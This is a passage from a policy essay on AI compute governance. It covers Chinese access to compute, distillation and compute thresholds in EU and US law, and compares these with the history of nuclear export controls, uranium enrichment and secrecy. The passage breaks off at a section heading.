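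Smuggling is hard to measure, but rented compute may well be larger. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a report on the Russian trade site ServerNews relaying the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign compute at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s could in principle supply V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about three hours. If these figures are roughly right, China was on its way to gaining access to the millions of chips that Amodei wanted to deny it, without importing them.

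Domestic chips have contributed less so far. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will provide about 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit how it can expand. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in the United States.

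The shortage is clearest when Chinese companies try to serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that open weights get around this problem because companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models, making them available to everyone, including the small groups that an absolute goal is meant to stop.

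### What companies gain from distillation

Distillation may be another part of the explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale, and American security agencies have taken up the complaint. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, which it attributes to original changes in the model's architecture and training.

It is hard to establish from outside how much Chinese models depend on distillation. DeepSeek acknowledged in its later paper on R1 that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some transfer happens even when nobody plans it. She Zongming's Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their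 defences. That is some evidence, but Moonshot could have collected data earlier or got past the defences. She Zongming also notes that Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months after the defences were strengthened, which many people took as a sign that the accusations of distillation were true.

Distillation can look just like a gain from published research, but stopping publication would do nothing to stop distillation. A company can block distillation and still publish its methods.

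### What can be learned about publication

The Chinese case shows that a company with limited chips can read the open literature, add to it and come within months of the frontier. It is unclear from this case how much the open literature contributed, because chips, distillation and talent also helped at the same time, and there is no comparable country that had the same chips but no access to the papers.

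OpenAI's first reasoning model gives a rough idea of what secrecy can achieve. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, using a method it had worked out largely for itself. Secrecy may have slowed DeepSeek down, but it kept the approach out of reach for less than half a year. DeepSeek then published its method, so American companies could no longer keep the basic idea secret.

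The longer record supports the same conclusion. The leading American labs had largely stopped describing their best models by 2023, yet Chinese models did not fall steadily further behind. If those labs' papers had been the main thing keeping China close, the gap should have grown. But universities, Meta and China's own companies kept publishing, so this is better evidence of what happens when a few labs turn secretive than of what would happen if publication ended generally.

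The next two years could show more clearly how much Chinese models depend on published methods. The United States is now trying to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together, while published methods remain freely available. If Chinese models stay about three months behind, published methods and Chinese research must account for most of their progress. If the lag grows to nine months or more, the other channels were important, though it will be hard to say which one.

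### From chips to cloud access and models

Each time Chinese companies found a way around the controls, the American government extended them to cover it. The controls first covered chips and the machines that make them, then memory. In May, BIS (2026) stressed in guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. The November rule extended the controls to access over the internet, and data centre owners must now know who their customers are and where those customers' parent companies are headquartered.

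The controls have also covered finished models, but less consistently. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of some models' weights, but the November 2026 rule formally abolished that control and most of the others. Five months earlier, the same department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models. So far, policing distillation has mostly been left to the companies, which watch for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train other models.

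None of these measures requires a licence to publish methods in a paper, though American officials have been willing to regulate almost everything else that helps a rival save compute.

Beijing has reportedly also considered restricting its own AI technology. It has the legal means, since China's list of technologies that need an export licence has included some AI methods since 2020, such as algorithms for personalised recommendations. But Moonshot released the weights of its best model in November 2026, which a general ban would have prevented. If Beijing stopped such releases, American companies would lose a source of free methods, and Chinese companies would lose the foreign data centres that now run their models.

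## How efficiency gains weaken legal compute thresholds

Governments also use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers have safety duties, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities and reporting to a regulator. The two figures now in use, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, date from 2023. Since then, developers have learned to build much better models with the same compute.

### What crossing the line triggers

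The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million.

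The European Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission's *Article 51* lists "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons for doing so. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, describes postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July.

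In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about training plans above the threshold, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share safety test results. The Commerce Department could update the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

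California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold, but a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

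### More models above the line

As training budgets grow, more training runs cross a fixed compute threshold. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) identified only a handful of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. By April 2025 there were about 30, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which also forecasts the numbers for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90 per cent range |
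|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release. They divided that compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Their data include only notable models, so the true numbers of models could be higher, but some of the models will never reach the European or American market.

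Cheaper chips also let smaller companies reach the threshold. With H100s at $2 an hour, running at 40 per cent of full speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. If a dollar keeps buying 1.4 times as many operations each year, that cost will halve about every two years. A threshold meant for the richest laboratories will then apply to many firms that could not have afforded such a run in 2023.

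A regulator can examine only a limited number of models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On the median forecast, there will be four or five models above 10²⁵ FLOP for each staff member by the end of 2028, though many of those models will be obsolete by then.

### Capable models below the line

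Efficiency gains can allow models trained with less compute than a legal threshold to outperform models trained with more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice the EU threshold in training compute, while DeepSeek-R1, which outscored it less than two years later, used less than half the threshold. Kimi K2 Thinking, also below the EU threshold, outscored Grok 3, which exceeded even the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law.

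The best models can also fall below the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than this to train GPT-5, which was among the strongest models when it was released in August 2025. If that is right, SB 53 would not have treated GPT-5 as a frontier model. The estimate is within a factor of two of the threshold, so GPT-5 could easily have exceeded it, but a law aimed at frontier models should not leave people guessing whether it covers such a model.

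Only some efficiency gains can move a model below a legal compute threshold. Mixture of experts reduces the number of operations, so DeepSeek's V3 stayed below the EU's threshold, while a conventional model of the same size would have been far above it. Eight-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all operations equally, regardless of precision. Software that keeps chips busier saves time and money but doesn't change the count either.

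The guidelines also exclude some compute from the count. A developer must count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. But it need not count the training of a "parent" model whose outputs it distils, or exploratory research that leads to more efficient methods. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and first uses 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments that show how to halve the compute needed. The final run takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model stays below the threshold even though the whole project used 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another developer who reads about the method can stay below the threshold without running the experiments.

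Lawmakers could close part of this gap. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Counting the compute used in research would be harder, because one experiment can improve many later models and nobody has a good way to divide its compute among them.

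Developers report their training compute themselves. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check these figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is a sensible check, but it can't distinguish a developer with a better method from one that has under-reported.

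### Hooker's criticism and the reply

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support legal thresholds. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi released the year before. By the usual formula, Llama took about a fifth as much training compute. She also argued that better data, tools and extra computation at run time improve a model without adding much to its training compute, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at a given amount of training compute. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and to include other measures of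 risk.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, draws on Hooker's work. It accepts that outsiders can verify compute and compare it across systems, often early in development, but warns that these advantages do not make compute a good measure of risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that single out large training runs or add costs for developers, though that does not affect Hooker's examples.

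Similar doubts influenced California's politics. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recounts that the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a 10²⁶ threshold.

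In a direct reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk and that efficiency gains make it cruder. But they argue that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter to identify which models to examine. Tests of the model should then determine which precautions it needs. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a high enough concentration of a pollutant leads to a full risk assessment. A first filter has to be easy to apply and available early, and a developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

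This works well for harmless models above the threshold, because the developer can pay for an evaluation, show that the model is safe and drop the extra precautions. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator has no reason to look at them. The Commission can designate such a model if it learns of it, but California's law gives regulators no comparable power.

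The record is too short to settle the argument. When Heim and Koessler wrote, no developer had officially reported a model above the US compute threshold, and six months later the order setting it had been revoked. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until August 2026. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it named the models instead of using a compute figure. Officials can do that once they know which models worry them, but they need another way to learn about models that no one has reported to them.

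### Computation at run time

Heim and Koessler's case also relied on how developers built models in 2024. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent, so they recommended counting only pre-training. They also thought that later improvements were unlikely to let a model catch up with models trained on orders of magnitude more compute.

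Reasoning models have weakened both points. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute for post-training. They conclude that pre-training compute has become a worse guide to capability, and admit they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

The larger gap is computation after training. A user can let a reasoning model work on a problem for longer, or have it try many times and pick the best answer. This doesn't add to the training total, but it can make the same weights perform like a much larger model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

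Regulators could allow for this by lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten. But the size of the effect depends on the task, and developers keep finding ways to increase it. A legal limit on run-time compute would be hard to apply because customers, not developers, often decide how much to use. If a model's weights are open, the developer may not know who the users are.

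Users pay for run-time computation on every task, which limits some kinds of misuse. A fraudster who wants to send millions of tailored messages needs a model that is cheap to run, but someone who needs only one working plan for an attack can afford to run a model for days.

### Lowering or raising the number

Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would eventually subject almost every general-purpose model, including those that cost about $140,000 in rented chips to train, to the duties meant for the most dangerous models. The Commission generally considers a language model "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. If required compute falls 3-fold a year, a threshold that was at 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would have to reach 10²³ by early 2028 to keep covering the same capabilities. At 10-fold a year, it would have reached 10²³ by the end of 2025.

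In practice, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

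Erben and colleagues explain why people disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given capability are reasons to raise it. They recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Epoch AI's estimate, though, that threshold would have missed GPT-5, the kind of model Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine.

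The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not read this as a fixed level. A model that matches GPT-4 today is therefore not necessarily one the Act was meant to cover. A moving standard makes sense if the purpose is to learn about new risks at the frontier. It is less reassuring if the purpose is to regulate every model above a fixed level of danger, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it is no longer advanced.

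### A line that follows the frontier

Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. This would give a regulator a much steadier workload than a fixed threshold would.

The drawback of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that one company's spending determines everyone else's duties. A threshold at a tenth of Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have been 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 would have been above it, but Kimi K2 Thinking would have been far below, despite outscoring Grok 3. A developer planning a run also could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished, and regulators would need to know the compute of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.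 Erben and colleagues suggest following the general trend in frontier training compute instead, so that one unusually large run matters less.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, would have required a licence to export to most of the world the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule tied this threshold to open models by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting their export would have achieved little when anyone could already download a better model. It also exempted published weights.

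Under this design, a company that published its weights could release its competitors' models from American export controls. DeepSeek or Moonshot could have done so from China. How often this happened would have depended on how officials compared models. If they used test scores, the control would have covered little more than the newest closed models, because open models were about three months behind as of this December. If they used training compute, an efficient open model might have had no effect on the control, since Kimi K2 Thinking used only about 4 per cent of 10²⁶ FLOP.

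### Compute adjusted for efficiency

Regulators could also multiply a model's training compute by the efficiency of its methods. This "effective compute" is the amount an older reference method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to the reference method

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using methods three years newer than the reference has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 10²⁷ FLOP if it improves 10-fold a year. A company could go to court over a difference that large, and both sides could cite published research.

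A regulator could try to measure each model's efficiency by training versions with and without a new method. Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive and ask whether enforcement authorities should have a budget for a limited number of them. Even then, a small experiment can understate the gain from a method that helps more at larger scale, and the company would have to reveal methods that it may have good reason to keep secret.

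### Testing capabilities or company size

Capability tests avoid this problem because models with the same abilities get the same score, however efficient they are. The Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one measure. Regulators would compare a model's combined score with that of a reference model. They could keep the same reference model to maintain a fixed standard, or replace it regularly to keep up with the frontier.

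A developer cannot run these tests until it has trained the model, so they provide no early warning. It could also train a model to do well on them, or leave out abilities that would raise the score above the threshold. General tests may also miss a narrow danger, since a model can be mediocre at mathematics and good at finding software flaws. Tests for specific dangers are better at catching these cases but cost more. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) therefore recommend the expensive safety evaluations only for models that pass a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Regulators must still decide which developers have to run the general test, and they may need a low compute threshold to do so.

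A revenue test is even easier to apply, because accountants already calculate revenue and better algorithms do not change what the figure means. It also spares universities and start-ups from duties they could hardly afford. In SB 53, however, the revenue test applies in addition to the compute threshold. A company with $500 million in revenue has no duties under the law until it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the revenue test does not bring capable models trained with less compute under the law.

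A legislature could instead apply the rules to every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. That would cover large developers regardless of their methods. It would still miss a small company that used published methods to build a dangerous model cheaply, and falling compute requirements will allow more small companies to do that.

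## Nuclear export controls and open physics

Supporters of controlling chips while leaving algorithms open can point to nuclear technology as a precedent. Physicists have published freely for decades and any student can learn how fission works, yet by 2025 only nine states had nuclear weapons. But while governments released the physics and much of the reactor engineering, they kept weapon design and the best ways of enriching uranium secret. Enrichment is the closest counterpart to algorithmic efficiency, because a better method lets a state make the same material in a smaller and cheaper plant.

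### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium that fuels them, and using that material to generate power, unless the government had declassified it. Most American secrecy law applies only to information that the government owns or controls, but this Act also covered data that a private person worked out alone, which lawyers describe as "born secret". Until 1969, someone who passed on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

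Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the nuclear programme, take topics out of the category but not add new ones. For eight years the AEC released little, and the United States refused to share nuclear technology with other countries. Acton calls this strategy "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. President Eisenhower abandoned it in 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful use. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let the AEC declassify whole categories at once. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor research that had been secret.

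Weapon design and most work on enrichment stayed secret. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that protects open research, left the law requiring this secrecy in force.

### Counting material and licensing equipment

Once countries began selling each other reactors, they needed a way to check that buyers were not making bombs. They gave this job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities.

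The inspectors' main tool is accounting. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need slightly more uranium-235 than that, and a practical weapon needs at least 80 per cent. An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste, but it cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so

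F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. If the right-hand side is too small, inspectors must determine whether the cause is a measurement error or theft. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a first bomb might require. Critics think even a beginner could build one with less.

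Exporting countries added controls on equipment. In the early 1970s the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries, drew up a "trigger list" of items that members would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set stricter conditions. The group later listed goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as a type of pressure gauge that can monitor either an enrichment plant or an ordinary industrial process.

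The designers of this system assumed that a plant for making bomb material would be too big to hide, so inspectors visited only the sites that a state declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. It relied on electromagnetic separation, a wartime technique that had been dismissed in a 1961 American study as too inefficient to worry about. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and 118 of the 184 states concerned had it in force by 2014.

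### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to learn whether a country could design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets. Officials called this the "Nth country" problem because nobody knew how many countries would follow the first four in building one. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the experiment.

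Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished physics PhDs. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to work only from public sources. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. A uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would have been quicker to design, but they thought implosion had more potential and was a more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build, and in April 1967 the laboratory gave it a "hypothetical test". James Frank, the weapon designer who edited their report, told them it would have made "a pretty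 impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. They considered the design credible without a real test, but saw no way to do the same for a hydrogen bomb.

Making the plutonium would have been a much larger job. The report assumed a country that wanted five to ten bombs a year. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, it would need a 200-megawatt reactor, processing plants and several hundred staff. The facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The experiment therefore suggests that a lack of material, more than a lack of knowledge, kept most countries from having a bomb.

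Knowledge may still have been a barrier to making a bomb. Dobson and Selden never had to build anything, and shaping a blast wave precisely enough to compress plutonium takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a paper. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since Livermore had picked these from the top quarter of American PhDs. Earlier disclosures also helped them, because unlike the scientists of America's wartime Manhattan Project, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Openness had already lowered the knowledge barrier, so preventing the spread of bombs depended mostly on controlling nuclear material.

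The government did not conclude that design secrets were worthless. It gave the physicists security clearances at the start because the law would make anything they invented secret, and its reviewers still withhold most of the report.

### The Progressive case

In 1979, the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after other people published much of the same information, and the magazine printed the article.

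Because the case ended this way, no higher court has decided whether the rule is compatible with the First Amendment. The law delayed one article but could not keep its contents secret once several people had worked them out. Publication did limited damage, since a reader who understood the principle would still have needed fissile material and a working fission bomb to set off the larger explosion. By contrast, someone who reads about a cheaper way to train a model can start using it on chips they already own.

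### How much work enrichment takes

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically the same, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the tiny difference in their weight. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

V assigns each stream a value that increases as the mixture gets further from half-and-half. Separative work is therefore the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it.

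Suppose a state wants 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and its waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The accounting equation shows that it needs about six tonnes of natural uranium. These contain 43 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 25 end up in the product and 18 in the waste. The second equation gives about 5,400 units of separative work.

That number depends only on the amounts and concentrations, so it is the same for every type of machine. A better machine uses less electricity, space and money per unit, so it is more like a faster chip than a better algorithm, which reduces the number of operations. With either improvement, the result for an inspector is similar, because the suspicious site gets smaller and uses less power.

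### From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

For decades after the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium mainly by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. In this method, called gaseous diffusion, one stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor α of at most 1.004. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, and it reaches an α of 1.2 to 1.5. The smallest number of stages n that can take uranium from the natural ratio R_F to the weapon ratio R_P is

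n = ln(R_P / R_F) / ln α

Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 requires raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,260-fold. That takes at least 1,800 stages of gaseous diffusion, but only 39 stages of centrifuges with a separation factor (α) of 1.2.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor of one stage | At most 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
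| Fewest stages to reach 90 per cent | About 1,800 | 18 to 39 |
| Power for a small weapons plant, estimated in 1960 | Hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands | 4 megawatts |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |

The 1960 estimates come from a study by the AEC's contractor Union Carbide, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). A centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square metre, about as much as a restaurant, and leaks so little gas that sensors more than a few kilometres away cannot detect it.

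*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp's comparison of wartime and later enrichment plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak, had 44 acres under one roof and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. By 2014, it might have cost as little as $20 million.

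If the power needed to enrich uranium fell about a hundredfold between 1945 and 1960, the average drop was 1.4-fold a year, much slower than the 3-fold or more that most studies find for AI training. The drop also came in one jump, when engineers changed methods, and inspectors have since had decades to adapt to the centrifuge.

### Zippe's report

American engineers had tried centrifuges during the Second World War and given up because the machines kept breaking. Scientists held prisoner in the Soviet Union, including the Austrian Gernot Zippe, solved the problem. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes three fairly simple changes they made. They balanced the rotor on the tip of a needle, like a spinning top, let it turn around its own centre of mass instead of a fixed axis, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. Engineers had known the necessary techniques since before the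 Manhattan Project, so the United States had lacked a good design, not advanced equipment.

The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and the AEC brought him to the University of Virginia to rebuild the centrifuge. He worked there from 1958 to 1960, and his final report, with diagrams, was unclassified. The director of Iraq's later centrifuge programme said he got his copy of the report from an Italian on the original distribution list.

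Zippe's machine was 30 centimetres long and did about 0.43 units of separative work a year. The state in the earlier example would have needed roughly 12,500 of them to make its uranium within a year. The German company Degussa soon had a version that was 50 per cent longer and 14 per cent faster. It did about one unit a year, which cut the number of machines needed to 5,400. Union Carbide then put no more than 15 people on the problem. Within 15 months they were making all the parts themselves and had a working chain of centrifuges.

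### The secrecy agreement of 1960

While Zippe was finishing his report, the AEC was trying to make the subject secret. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) follows the negotiations through declassified documents. American secrecy alone would have achieved little, since West Germany had the most advanced programme in the West and the Dutch and British were working on centrifuges too. In July 1960, American officials visited all three countries. West Germany could not legally classify its work if the Dutch or British left theirs open, and its diplomats feared that sudden secrecy would look like a sign of a bomb programme. A trade magazine soon printed a leaked account of the talks, which infuriated the Germans. By early 1961 the four governments had nevertheless informally agreed to classify new work.

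Few of those involved expected secrecy to solve the problem. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, had presented his results at a second Geneva conference in 1958 and thought secrecy came a "bit late". British experts believed that someone could already build an inefficient but usable plant from published papers. AEC chairman John McCone said that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but still thought it was worth trying.

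Union Carbide estimated how many years different countries would need to build a small secret plant. In a second study in 1964, it also asked how much difference knowledge of American work would make.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate without American knowledge | 1964 estimate with American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
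| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

If these guesses were right, secrecy delayed a country with some industry by two to three years, and a country without any by considerably more. Ending AI publication would cause a delay of about one to three and a half years, according to the rough calculation earlier. Neither estimate is firm, but in both, secrecy delays other countries rather than stopping them permanently.

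Secrecy also had drawbacks. General Electric and Dow Chemical had wanted to develop centrifuges openly, and Groth warned that state secrecy would discourage investment. By the end of 1966, only 500 to 600 Americans had ever held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

### Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Despite the agreement, he copied Urenco's secret centrifuge designs after India's 1974 nuclear test and took them home. Pakistan still needed parts and machine tools, which it bought from foreign companies through a secret purchasing network. The United States tried only half-heartedly to stop these purchases, because other Cold War aims came first.

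From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya, and North Korea also obtained the technology. Pakistan built bombs, but Libya made little progress with the equipment it bought before giving up its programme. Kemp doubts that Khan's designs helped Iran much, because he thinks it could have progressed faster with the simpler Soviet centrifuge that Zippe had described publicly.

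### Laser enrichment

Under Atomic Energy Commission rules from 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new enrichment methods until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities. In 1992, Australian scientists developed SILEX, which uses lasers to separate uranium isotopes and might be cheaper than centrifuges. The American and Australian governments classified SILEX in June 2001, even though a private company had developed it. The owners did not object, according to Secrecy News (2001). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls privately developed classified information "the rarest of birds" in American secrecy policy, although a later correction from the Federation mentions at least one other case.

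The same rule for AI would leave small experiments open and restrict a method once a large training run had shown that it worked. That would often be too late, because thousands of people could read about a method, as they could with Muon, before anyone tried it in a frontier-scale model.

Classification also left open whether anyone should build a SILEX plant. GE Hitachi, which had taken over the rights, applied for an American licence in 2009 and received it in 2012. According to Acton, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered only whether the company could keep the details secret, and left all other proliferation questions to the rest of the government, which ignored them. The only proliferation assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail was the company's own. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. Acton worried that a profitable plant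 would show other countries that laser enrichment was worth pursuing, even if no detail ever leaked. Labs that reconstructed OpenAI's o1 benefited similarly from knowing that its approach was worth pursuing.

### Kemp's argument and the replies

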